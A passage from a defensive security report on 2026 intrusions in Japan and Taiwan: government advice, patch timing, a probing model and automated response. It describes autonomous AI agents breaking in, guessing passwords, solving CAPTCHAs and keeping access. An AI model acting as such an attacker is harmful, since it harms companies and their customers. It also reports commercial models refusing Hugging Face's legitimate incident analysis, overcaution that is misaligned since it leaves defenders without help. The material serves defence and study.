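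JPCERT/CC gave dates of activity for most of the nine addresses in type E. The earliest was active from 23 September, and six of the seven with a known end date stopped on 19 or 20 October. A company that keeps its logs for 30 days had to search on the day of the update to cover the whole period. Blocking the addresses now would achieve little, since attackers can move to others and, as JPCERT/CC notes, legitimate users may have taken these over. The addresses are more useful for searching old logs, including backups. Teams elsewhere in the region can use them too, because JPCERT/CC's examination of attack servers found attacks on web services outside Japan. They should take the addresses from the alert itself, because JPCERT/CC keeps revising it.

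### The NCO's 23 measures

The NCO's first notice, issued on 9 October, was four pages long and addressed businesses with sensitive data or large amounts of personal data. The 13-page notice of 5 November addresses any business that handles personal data through a website or mobile app, however little it holds. *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the two notices and counts 23 example measures in the new one.

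The NCO blamed several of the leaks on missing basic precautions at the company or a contractor. It named careless app development, misconfigured websites, and software that was out of support or had known flaws. It also thought the attackers had probably used AI to study and break into their targets.

The NCO arranged the measures under eight headings, which this table merges into four purposes.

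| Purpose | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is exposed and close it | 7 | Record which software each system contains; deal first with flaws that attackers already exploit; find open management pages and test environments |
| Build apps that refuse improper requests | 6 | Consider likely threats before development; check permissions on the server; keep keys out of the program code |
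| Test and watch continuously | 5 | Set a standard that a system must meet before release; repeat tests during operation; monitor logs |
| Control suppliers and outside software | 5 | Require a second proof of identity from contractors; put security terms in contracts; plan for serious flaws in software components |

The permission check deserves particular attention from any company with an app. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) had warned on 13 October that some servers check who a user is but not what that user may see. For example, if a user's app requests the details of customer 1001 and the user changes the number to 1002, the server returns another customer's details. When the numbers run in sequence, an attacker can collect the whole customer list this way without exploiting any flaw in the app.

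A team can test for this with two customer accounts of its own. It logs in with the first account and records the request that fetches the customer's details, using an intercepting proxy, a program that displays and edits traffic between an app and its server. It then replaces the customer number with the second account's and resends the request, which the server should refuse. The team repeats this for orders, addresses and receipts, then tries the same requests with an expired token and with no token. Finally, it tries to call administrator functions from a customer account, preferably on a test copy, because a successful call could change real data.

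Besides keeping a list of supplier contacts, the NCO wants companies to find every VPN, remote desktop and maintenance line through which contractors connect, and to remove accounts and administrator rights that contractors no longer need. It also wants contracts to cover subcontracting, notice of incidents, and deletion of data when the work ends. The NCO reminded companies that they themselves bear the consequences of a break-in through a contractor. But it cautioned them against using their bargaining power to push the whole cost of security onto a contractor, which seems wise, because a small contractor may agree to the terms and then be unable to keep them.

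The NCO encourages companies to use AI for testing and monitoring, but wants a person to check the basis for the AI's findings and confirm the final decision. *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認* (Umebayashi, 2026) gives a shorter summary and links to the NCO's document. A team that puts a measure into a policy or contract should take the exact wording from that document.

### Low-risk weaknesses in combination

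The NCO's most unusual warning is that, in some cases, attackers may have broken in by combining several weaknesses that earlier security assessments had rated as fairly low risk.

An assessor usually rates each weakness on its own. Suppose a company's staff tool has a login page on the internet that shows "no such user" for an unknown email address and "wrong password" for a real one. The page also allows unlimited attempts and does not ask for a second proof of identity. An assessor might rate each of these weaknesses as low or medium, since none of them gives access by itself. But an attacker can use the error messages to find out which employees have accounts, and the unlimited attempts to try common passwords on all of them. Without a second proof of identity, one correct guess is enough to log in.

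Skilled human testers have always been able to build such chains, but it takes time, and few attackers would have spent a day on a small shop. If AI agents can do it with little effort, small shops become worth attacking. The NCO similarly says that larger-scale attacks have become easier and that businesses of every size are now targets.

The evidence for the warning is thin. The NCO named no cases, gave no numbers, and wrote only that combined weaknesses may have been the cause. Still, acting on it takes little effort. For each internet-facing system that holds personal data or leads to it, a team can review all the findings from its last assessment together, including the low-severity ones. For each finding, the team asks what an intruder would know or be able to do after using it, and whether that would make another finding more useful to the intruder.

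An organization does not have to fix every weakness it finds this way, because fixing one may be enough to stop the attack. In the example, an administrator could limit login attempts in a few minutes, which would make guessing passwords far slower. Requiring a second proof of identity would protect better but take longer to introduce.

### Where the official advice and TrendAI's findings differ

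The official guidance and the checks drawn from TrendAI's three cases recommend the same basic steps: finding internet-facing systems, installing updates, blocking outside access to management pages, protecting settings files, and limiting how far an intruder can get from a public server. JPCERT/CC and the NCO present these as general precautions, while TrendAI found traces of attackers looking for each of the weaknesses they address.

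The authorities give much more attention to mobile apps than TrendAI does. None of TrendAI's three cases centred on an app's APIs, but JPCERT/CC, NICT and the NCO all treat these APIs as a main route to the leaked data. A company that tested only for the problems in TrendAI's cases could miss an API that lets strangers download its customer list. The authorities also cover contracts with suppliers and the deletion of old data. JPCERT/CC adds that companies should be ready to warn customers about misuse of leaked data.

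The targets in TrendAI's cases include AI workflow platforms and inference services, neither of which appears among JPCERT/CC's five types or the NCO's eight headings. TrendAI also named the makers of the edge devices that one operator attacked, and said CyberStrikeAI can produce fake login pages in Japanese.

The difference probably comes from each organization's sources. JPCERT/CC relied heavily on reports from or about victims, and that autumn many victims were consumer businesses with websites and apps. TrendAI examined the attackers' own files. A company with a customer app should therefore start with the authorities' API measures, while a manufacturer with no app but 40 branch routers would do better to start with the edge devices.

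### Requests and legal duties

The NCO phrased its 23 measures as requests, and JPCERT/CC's countermeasures are recommendations. Skipping one of them is not in itself an offence.

But Japanese law already requires companies to protect personal data. Article 23 of the Personal Information Protection Act requires a business to take "necessary and appropriate" security measures, and article 25 requires it to supervise contractors who handle the data. 日本時事新聞 argues that companies should read the NCO's measures as examples of how to meet these duties. This may go a little too far, since what is necessary depends on the business and the data. Still, a company that leaked data through an open management page, weeks after the government had warned about such pages, would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate. The Personal Information Protection Commission announced on 7 October that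 it would investigate reported leaks and use its powers where needed.

One request may soon move closer to being a duty. The commission plans to revise its guidelines on security measures, with a target of January 2027, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (Jxck, 2026), a web engineer's summary of the government's emergency plans. The same plans urge companies to delete personal data they do not need.

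The Act also applies these duties to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan in order to sell them goods or services, so the NCO's notice is also relevant to, for example, an online shop in Singapore with customers in Japan.

Since 1 October 2026, operators of core infrastructure, such as the electricity and gas companies that the government designates, have also had to report an attack on their important computers "promptly" after noticing it and again within 30 days, as 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026) explains. On 6 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for the first report to arrive within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. This is a target for now, because the reporting rules set no number of hours. An operator can prepare by deciding who may send the first report. It can send that report before the investigation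 is complete, because the rules require it to include only what the operator knows at the time.

### The planned rescue squad

Advice is of limited use to a company that has already been breached and has nobody who can investigate. On 26 October, Takaichi told the NCO to set up a way to bring in private experts, from the first response through to recovery (Prime Minister's Office, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議*, 2026).

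The emergency package that ministers agreed to on 6 November includes a "cyber rescue squad" of government and private specialists. *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the squad would help organizations with their initial response to an attack. For serious attacks, the government would send a joint response team with members from the NCO, other ministries, the police and the Self-Defense Forces. Jxck says that team is meant for cases that affect national security, so it would be unlikely to help a hacked online shop.

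It is less clear which companies the rescue squad would help. It would go to organizations that need government support, but that could describe almost every small company with a serious intrusion. Jxck expects ordinary web businesses to deal mostly with the Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai ("helpers"), an existing service for small and medium-sized companies. The package would add help with recovery and backups to that service.

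Two other planned teams could reach a company earlier. An outreach team, due in November, would warn organizations that seem likely to be attacked. A police unit would secure logs and other evidence at the start of an investigation, which might have helped the invented retailer with its AI tool.

The government plans to set up the squad's secretariat by the end of fiscal 2026 (March 2027), according to Jiji Press. The first funding, about 10 billion yen that the cabinet released on 6 November, went to other measures: 4.1 billion for police equipment and related costs, 3.8 billion for the Digital Agency's own systems, and 2 billion for AI-assisted checks of important government systems. Takaichi asked ministers to keep working on funds for the rest of the package.

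A company in Japan with a known or suspected break-in can contact the police or the special help desk that IPA opened for such cases on 16 October. IPA takes enquiries by telephone and email. A company that wants investigators on site the same day has to arrange that with a private firm, and it will get better terms if it does so before an attack.

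## The case for closing known weaknesses first

Many specialists commenting on the autumn's break-ins told companies to fix long-standing weaknesses and worry less about AI. TrendAI made the same point in its remark about unlocked doors. It added, in a passage that The Hacker News quotes, that the kinds of door and the weaknesses that leave them open "have not changed".

Several Japanese experts had reached much the same conclusion two weeks earlier, when ＠IT interviewed them between 6 and 9 October 2026. In Tabuchi's article, Hiroshi Kawaguchi, head of the firm Kawaguchi Sekkei, guessed that the attackers had used some kind of AI to probe and attack on a large scale, but said he had no evidence. He blamed the losses on neglect, saying that the victims' systems had had flaws and bad settings for months or years and that the owners had been lucky not to be attacked sooner. Sen Ueno warned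 that blaming AI for Japan's losses distracts from the real causes.

Toshio Nawa told ＠IT that a rise in disclosures does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks, since some announcements concerned older break-ins or a supplier shared by several companies. On 6 October, he saw no basis for attributing the incidents to AI or a single attacker. GMO Cybersecurity's discovery of ARTEX on 19 October made part of that assessment outdated, but his distinction between disclosures and attacks still holds. Yasuhiko Taniwaki, president of the internet provider IIJ and a former deputy head of the government's cybersecurity centre, repeated it in November in an interview with Nonaka (2026), *｢AIの仕業｣なのか？*.

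Takayuki Sugiura, who heads the Japan Hackers Association, said that AI agents had become better at breaking into systems than the average security engineer. This is compatible with Kawaguchi's view, since even a highly skilled attacker may prefer to exploit a known weakness that has not been fixed.

These views imply that a company should fix the weaknesses it knows about or could easily find before it pays for anything meant to detect intruders or act faster than they do. Attackers get in through those weaknesses, and they can't use one that has been fixed, however many agents they have.

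### Whether the entry points are old

Evidence from before the autumn supports closing known weaknesses first. ITmedia's *システムが止まった その1週間、情シスは何をしていたのか？* reviewed 12 security incidents in Japan in 2025, including the attacks on the brewer Asahi and the office supplier Askul. The main causes were neglected vulnerabilities, poorly managed overseas sites and logins without multi-factor authentication. Kashiwamura's *なぜ「セキュリティ投資」を増やしてもサイバー攻撃の被害は減らないのか* (2025) drew on security vendors' breach reports and found that many intrusions combined known flaws with cheap tools. He argued that attacks had changed mainly by becoming cheaper and more industrial, with work divided among specialists, and less by becoming more sophisticated. He was writing in December 2025, a month after CyberStrikeAI's code first appeared, so AI agents can hardly explain the pattern.

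This evidence probably overstates somewhat the share of break-ins that used old weaknesses. An investigator who finds an unpatched flaw on a compromised server may accept it as the explanation and stop looking, and an intruder who used an unknown flaw may leave no traces that anyone recognizes.

Kashiwamura also notes that the number of damaging attacks kept rising even though Japanese companies were spending more on security than ever. He thinks many of them bought expensive products because they believed attackers had become more sophisticated. If he is right, they spent the money on the wrong things, which would support closing known weaknesses first. But finding and closing those weaknesses may be harder than it sounds, especially in a large company with thousands of systems.

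### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Some weaknesses, such as a factory password, stay the same for years, but new software flaws appear every week. A flaw normally becomes public with a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue, and from then on both attackers and owners know about it.

In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck, a US company that sells information about exploited flaws, identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, so no owner could have installed an update in time. They exploited another 15% within a month of publication.

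For the remaining 61%, a company that installed every update within a month would have been patched before the first known attack. The real margin could be smaller, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces late. However, the first attack anywhere in the world usually hits another organization, so any one company may have more time to patch.

Other companies publish much shorter times. Rapid7 (2026), another US security company, reports that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. According to *Rapid7 Report* (2026), a summary of the same research, the median time until such a flaw was in use fell from 8.5 days to 5. Mimura (2026), in *AIの自律型サイバー攻撃が実環境へ、日本は中国国家支援型攻撃の標的3位*, cites a figure from Microsoft's annual report of under 24 hours to turn a flaw into a weapon, but this may mean only that a working attack exists.

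Rapid7's figure of 5 days and VulnCheck's of 80 differ largely because of what each company counted. VulnCheck included old flaws that attackers first used in 2026, some more than four years after publication. Rapid7 looked only at new and severe flaws, so long delays were unlikely to appear in its data. It also measured the time until a flaw entered the official US list of exploited flaws, and that list is much shorter than VulnCheck's. Of 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy machines, only 12 were on the official list. For a severe new flaw in a popular internet-facing product, five days is the safer planning figure.

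About 30% of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws had been public for over a year before anyone was known to exploit them. A team that repairs only flaws on a list of those known to be exploited would have left all of these open until the first attacks. It makes sense to start with that list, since only about 1.4 flaws became known as exploited for every 100 published in the period. But the other flaws need a deadline too, even if it is a month or a quarter.

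It is harder to find out how quickly organizations install updates. The autumn's best example is PHP2Shell, a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. On 21 October, GMO was recommending temporary measures for owners who could not wait for the official fix, and that evening Prime Minister Takaichi publicly urged people to deal with the flaw at once. By 6 November, 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to a headline in ＠IT. So after roughly two weeks, at most 37% were safe, and some of those may never have had the flaw.

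The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. The criteria include evidence of exploitation, public exposure and whether an attack can be automated. PHP2Shell suggests that most owners take far longer.

### A simple model of the race

Attackers with AI agents may find a weakness before its owner closes it. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) raises this objection, saying companies must assume that attackers will weaponize public flaws within hours, where they once took weeks. If so, defenders may not benefit much from the weaknesses being old.

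A simple model illustrates how much speed matters, though its numbers are not measurements. Suppose attackers test a particular weakness at random moments, on average r times a day. The chance that nobody tests it in t days is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that somebody finds it in that time is 1 − e^(−rt).

| Average probing rate | Repair in 6 hours | Repair in 1 day | Repair in 7 days | Repair in 30 days |
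|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 30 days | 0.8% | 3.3% | 21% | 63% |
| Once a week | 3.5% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| Once a day | 22% | 63% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

If attackers probe once every 30 days, a company that takes a week over a repair has a 21% chance of being too late. If they probe once a day, it will almost certainly be too late. The risk depends only on the probe rate multiplied by the repair time, so when attackers probe 30 times as often, the company has to work 30 times as fast to keep the risk at 21%. It would have to finish the repair in about 5.6 hours, which few companies could manage on a working day, let alone during the New Year holiday.

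Removing the system altogether avoids the race, because outsiders cannot probe a server that no longer exists. If the invented retailer had deleted its test server in 2023, the probing rate in 2026 would not affect it. Outsiders also cannot probe a management page that is reachable only from the internal network.

The number of weaknesses matters as much as the speed of repair. Suppose a company has ten weaknesses, each probed independently once every 30 days. The chance that an attacker finds at least one within a week is 90%. Either repairing all ten in half the time or permanently removing five beforehand would reduce that chance to 69%. I think the best reason to put removal first is that the company has to do it only once, whereas it would have to repeat the faster repairs for every new flaw.

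The model also quantifies the luck Kawaguchi described. If a weakness had an even chance of going undiscovered for three years, attackers must have probed it only about once every four years on average. If the rate then rises to once a month, the chance of discovery reaches one half in about three weeks. Such a rise would cause a wave of break-ins through old weaknesses without any new method of attack, which is roughly what TrendAI and Kawaguchi think happened.

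Police figures provide a partial check. Taniwaki cited National Police Agency sensors that recorded 13,687 suspicious connections per day for each internet address in the first half of 2026, about 51% more than a year earlier. That is about one every six seconds, though most are presumably attempts to find something the machine does not have. The share that test for a given weakness is unknown. If it were one in 410,000, an address would be tested for that weakness about once every 30 days, and if it were one in 13,700, about once a day.

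An increase of 51% would shorten a safe repair time of seven days to about 4.6 days, which is uncomfortable but still much longer than 5.6 hours. The rate has probably risen since the summer, though. The police figures stop in June, and investigators have since found the roughly 1,000 suspected attack servers, of which JPCERT/CC is tracking 600 to 700, according to The Straits Times.

Real attackers also rush to probe for a flaw in the days after its publication, so the first hours matter more than the formula implies. GMO Cybersecurity found campaigns that each focused on particular sectors, so a company might see few probes for months and then a great many in one night.

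### Flaws that nobody knows about yet

A company cannot put a flaw on its repair list if it does not know the flaw exists. Kitabatake (2026), in *首相が｢大至急｣と警告"PHP騒動"は序章だった*, treats PHP2Shell as the start of something longer, because AI can expose in minutes a defect that people have overlooked for ten years. Around the same time, people were finding a series of flaws in other standard software.

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI helped find. VulnCheck traced 1,061 of them and confirmed that 14, or 1.3%, had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Its researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that access to advanced models was, for now, more likely to help defenders, who can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. But his count ended in June, and he left open whether the rate would rise as capable models became more widely available.

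An update repairs only the flaw it was written for, but if a firewall's management page is unreachable from the internet, an outsider cannot directly attack any flaw in it, including those not yet discovered. A team short of time should therefore take unnecessary pages and servers offline before updating the remaining systems. This won't protect the public part of an online shop, which has to be reachable.

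### Passwords that still work

Nishio observed that credentials from almost all the victims had been on sale shortly before the attacks. This fits the argument for closing known weaknesses first less well than his colleagues' remarks do. A recently stolen password is a new weakness that its owner may not know about, and an intruder can log in with it without exploiting any flaw.

*Rapid7 Report* shows that 43.9% of the incidents Rapid7's responders handled began with a valid account that lacked multi-factor authentication. This figure supports closing known weaknesses first, since a login that accepts a password alone is a well-known weakness that its owner can remove.

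These measures are less effective against an intruder who takes over an administrator's own computer and uses a session that is already open. In *国家サイバー統括室「個人情報の漏えい等につながる不正アクセスへの対策」*, the software engineer Wakasugi (2026) criticizes the NCO's notice for leaving out this case. One remedy, which Takanori Nishiyama recommends in Computer Weekly, is to give administrators their extra rights only while they need them, so that an intruder finds no permanent rights to take over. His employer, Keeper Security, sells software for this, but a small team can get part of the benefit by using separate accounts for administration and email.

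Nawa's advice also goes beyond closing entry points. He told ＠IT that someone using stolen credentials can look much like an ordinary user, so a company should monitor what an account retrieves after login, and how much. He wants companies to be able to detect or restrict bulk queries and downloads. This suggests that even someone sympathetic to closing known weaknesses first would spend part of the budget on detection.

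### Systems that have to stay online

A forgotten test server is easy to remove, but removing the system that takes a company's orders is nearly impossible. ITmedia reports that system shutdowns at several companies in 2026 stopped frozen food shipments and taxi dispatch, and that recovery took a week in some cases. An owner who has seen that happen will hesitate to switch off a working system over a flaw that attackers may never exploit. Updating in a hurry is also risky, because a bad update can cause an outage.

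VPN gateways are a particularly difficult case because their login pages have to stay open for staff. Sugiura points out in INTERNET Watch's *VPNがあるのは外から分かるので狙われる。パッチ当てはもう自動化するしかない* (2026) that outsiders can see when a company has a VPN gateway, which makes the gateway a target.

Until an update is ready, a team can usually reduce the risk without switching the system off. It can disable the vulnerable function, allow connections only from known addresses, or put a filter in front of the system. If none of these is possible, somebody has to decide whether to stop the service. Nawa says the IT department cannot make that decision alone, and that managers and business departments should agree on the criteria beforehand. If a company starts this discussion only after a flaw becomes public, meetings could easily take up the 5.6 hours in the model.

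### Companies without security staff

The anonymous expert who told ＠IT that basic measures need not cost money was probably thinking of a first clean-up. A shop owner can delete an old server or change a default password in an afternoon. Wakasugi is less optimistic, because the NCO's measures also require careful design, testing and constant attention to new flaws and attack methods. He thinks the money and working hours this takes are very hard to sustain, and suspects that many organizations lack the resolve to do the work even when they know what is necessary.

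Both are plausible, and the difference matters most for small companies. Suppose a shop has only one person looking after its systems, and that person checks for updates once a month. A flaw that appears halfway between two checks stays open for 15 days. In the model, with one probe a week, an attacker has an 88% chance of finding it in that time. Telling this person to work faster won't help much if updates are a small part of the job.

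A small company is better off with fewer systems to patch. It can run its shop on a hosted service whose provider installs the updates, though it then depends on that provider's security, as the customers of Scala Communications found out. It can also turn off remote access that nobody uses. It can turn on automatic updates for the rest and accept that one will occasionally break something. Sugiura thinks companies of any size now have no choice but to automate patching.

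## The case for automating the defence

Automatic patching is part of a wider proposal to let software do much of the defenders' work, including cutting off an intruder, because people are too slow. Trend Micro argued for this in *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), an analysis of the first half of the year published two months before its CyberStrikeAI report. The analysis warns that defenders cannot keep up with "machine-speed threats" if they wait for a person to analyse each attack and decide what to do, and concludes that they need machine-speed measures of their own.

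Its examples are two pieces of malicious software. LAMEHUG, from July 2025, generated its code during the attack. JADEPUFFER, from July 2026, was an extortion operation that exploited Langflow. Trend Micro describes it as reportedly the first autonomous ransomware, in which an AI agent broke in, stole credentials, gave itself more rights, destroyed data and left the ransom note. When one step failed, the agent found the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds, according to Tenable, and few human defenders would have opened the alert by then.

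This fits TrendAI's later remark about unlocked doors. Closing known weaknesses makes a break-in less likely, and automation is meant to limit what an intruder can do in the minutes after getting in.

### The response time as a sum

Defenders can confine an intruder to the first compromised machine if

alert + triage + decision + containment < breakout time

The alert term is the time from first access until a security product raises an alarm. Triage is working out whether the alarm is real, and the decision step is getting permission to act.

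CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

The response times in this table are invented, in minutes.

| Response | Alert | Triage | Decision | Containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
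| People do everything after the alert | 5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 75 |
| Software sorts and contains, a person decides | 5 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 28 |
| Software does everything | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The manual response finishes 46 minutes too late to stop an average intruder, and it would have been too late in 2024 as well, while the fully automatic response finishes with 21 minutes to spare. The mixed response finishes with one minute to spare, because faster triage accounts for 39 of the 67 minutes that full automation saves. A company that is reluctant to let software cut people off can get more than half the benefit by automating only the sorting of alerts. But the 20 minutes allowed for a decision are realistic only if somebody with authority answers the phone, which could take hours at three on a Sunday morning.

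Twenty-nine minutes is not a safe target. It is an average, which a few slow intruders can pull up, so more than half of intruders may be faster. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. Even the automatic response in the table would have come four minutes too late, and faster triage would not have been enough because the alert alone took five minutes.

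### Newer figures

On 1 September 2026 CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, declared breakout time obsolete as a measure at the company's conference in Las Vegas. SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) quotes the analyst Dave Vellante's paraphrase: "There is no breakout time." The idea is that an agent moves from one step to the next without pausing. Another analyst, Krista Case, noted that such attacks were not yet happening at scale.

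The timings of actual intrusions are more mixed. *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* (Cardiet, 2026), written for the security company Vectra AI, compares how long five intrusions took. One attacker, apparently helped by language models, gained administrator rights in a cloud account in under ten minutes. Agents working towards a person's objectives took just under ten hours for a much larger intrusion, and a ransomware gang using no AI took just under 17 hours. The two attacks with the least human direction were the slowest, at about four days and four and a half days. The intrusions had different aims and end points, so they cannot establish how much time AI saves, but they do contradict the idea that handing more tasks to agents always makes an attack faster.

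Other figures measure the time to data theft, which matters more to a company with customer records. *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (Milburn, 2026) reports that this time fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. The manual response in the table would be three minutes too late. The *Threat Hunting Report* for the first half of 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group usually deceived employees by telephone, so a very fast theft does not need an AI agent.

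### What software can do by itself

**Finding exposed systems.** A scheduled program can repeat the outside scan every day, compare the results with the company's list and message the owner of anything new. In a cloud account, it can also close a new public server that has no named owner. The scan should include backup and test systems. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports a warning from Taiwanese officials that AI agents use these to reach other systems.

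Software can compare the team's inventory with vendors' notices and rank the flaws it finds as the team would. It installs each patch on a test machine and checks that the application still works, for example by placing a test order. It then patches a few live servers, waits, and continues to the rest if they run normally or restores the old version if they don't.

The volume of flaws is one reason to automate the defence. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the industry had identified roughly 7,400 flaws in June 2026 alone, and that the traditional 30-day patching cycle was becoming obsolete (Underhill, 2026, *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*). CrowdStrike also found that, for flaws with public attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. Some of that early activity may be harmless. For one Linux flaw in April, about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours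 were related to testing based on the public code.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs advises organizations to concentrate their limited staff on the key flaws that attackers exploit, mainly to speed up mitigation and recovery. Automating routine updates makes this easier.

**Sorting alerts.** A human analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, according to Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach*. CrowdStrike handles more than 100,000 a week. At 25 alerts a shift and five shifts a week, investigating them all would take more than 800 analysts. Software can collect the facts about each alert, such as what the account normally does. It can then close alerts that match a known harmless pattern and pass the rest to an analyst with a summary. Underhill writes that CrowdStrike checks a sample of its agents' decisions against what a senior analyst would have done.

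Automated triage must also alert responders quickly, as an incident at the AI platform company Hugging Face showed. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent system broke into the company's infrastructure in July and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI triage connected the signals and identified an attack. But it failed to rate the alert as urgent and call the team on duty, which lost "precious time", according to a later account that Cardiet quotes. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

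Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own machines. A company that plans to rely on AI during an incident should test its chosen model on this kind of work beforehand.

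Security software can isolate a laptop or server by blocking every connection except the one to the security team's console. The machine stays on, and the team can reconnect it quickly if the alarm was false.

Changing a password often leaves existing sessions open. The software has to disable the account and end its sessions, both at the central login service and in each application that keeps its own.

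Unit 42, the incident response team at the US security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the ten-hour intrusion from Cardiet's comparison in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. The agents had set up overlapping ways to get back in, including login keys, cloud identities and the systems that build the victim's software. If defenders close these one at a time, the intruder can use one to restore another. Unit 42 therefore recommends an automated procedure that revokes credentials, ends sessions, freezes the software-building systems and isolates cloud accounts at the same time.

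Software can grant administrator rights only for the task at hand. For example, an administrator asks for rights over one server for an hour and confirms the request with a security key. The software grants the rights and withdraws them when the hour is up. If an administrator needs them for four hours a week, the account has them about 2% of the time.

Nishiyama, who recommends such temporary rights in Computer Weekly, also wants software to end privileged sessions immediately when activity in them is abnormally fast. This needs some care, because the software could also cut off administrators' scripts, which work faster than any person.

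### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

Taiwan faced an attack by cooperating agents before Japan did. OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack* carries the opening of a Financial Times report on the attack. Over four days at the start of July 2026, a tool built from open-source software ran up to eight agents at a time and mapped 21 government systems. The Israeli company Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* (2026).

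The agents started with a government portal. They read the code it sends to every visitor and found the addresses of connected systems and details of the login service. They then generated likely passwords from employee identifiers, used text recognition to solve the CAPTCHAs, and got into 85 accounts, Tenable reports. The portal shared single sign-on with an internal system, so 84 of those accounts worked there too. The attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned government suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

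Most of these counts come from reports that the attackers' tool generated about its own activity, though Cardiet notes that Dream itself checked the single sign-on figure. Dream's statements are also hard to reconcile. Its blog post, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure", but its spokesperson told another publication that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach. Taiwan's government did confirm an attack. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that the digital ministry found that the attack combined manual work with AI agents and said the affected bodies had dealt with it.

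The delay in raising the alarm probably did more harm than slow work after it. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the four-day operation ended, when the speed of containment hardly mattered. The agents worked in 12 waves averaging about eight hours each, so even the hypothetical team that needs 75 minutes could have interrupted the attack early if an alarm had sounded on the first morning.

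Automation would have helped because there were so many accounts to secure. A script could secure 85 accounts in minutes. A person who needs ten minutes for each would take about 14 hours, during which the agents could guess more passwords.

The script would need a trigger. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* points out that each request on its own looked like part of a security scan, and that the same account's next actions on another system were the telling sign. A rule could, for example, suspend an account that logs in after a burst of failed guesses and then opens a system it has never used. The rule would have to end the sessions on both systems, because otherwise the intruder could continue in the second.

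Even an instant response would have failed against some of the weaknesses. According to Cardiet, certain APIs gave valid sessions to anybody who asked, and one accepted unsigned login tokens. If software had cancelled a forged token, the attackers could have kept forging new ones until somebody repaired the API. Requiring a second proof of identity might have protected the 85 accounts regardless of how fast the defenders responded.

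### Fifty harmless sessions for every two hostile ones

Software that cuts people off will sometimes cut off the wrong ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day, of which 2 are hostile. Its software recognizes 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it cuts off

- 2 × 0.99 ≈ 2 hostile sessions
- 9,998 × 0.005 ≈ 50 harmless sessions

Only about 4% of the sessions the software cuts off are hostile, because harmless sessions are so much more common. Detecting every hostile session would barely raise that share. For half of the cut-offs to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.02%, or one harmless session in 5,000.

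Whether 50 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what the software does to the users it flags. If it locks each account until the help desk releases it half an hour later, the company loses 25 working hours a day. If it only asks each user to log in again with a passkey, which takes perhaps 30 seconds, the company loses 25 minutes. An intruder with a stolen session can't pass that test, though one who controls the employee's computer may be able to wait until the employee logs in.

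The company could instead have people review all 52 flagged sessions. By Prophet Security's estimate, that would take about two analysts a full shift, and the intruders would have hours to work.

A second check can reduce the number of harmless sessions the software cuts off. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the software cuts off about 2.5 harmless sessions a day and 1.9 hostile ones. This only works if the two checks go wrong for different reasons. For example, an employee who travels abroad with a new laptop may well fail both a location check and a device check.

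Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. If a few wrong passwords lock an account, an intruder can lock out the administrators just when the company needs them. The company should keep an emergency account that the automation cannot disable, and store that account's security key in a safe.

### When urgent patching causes an outage

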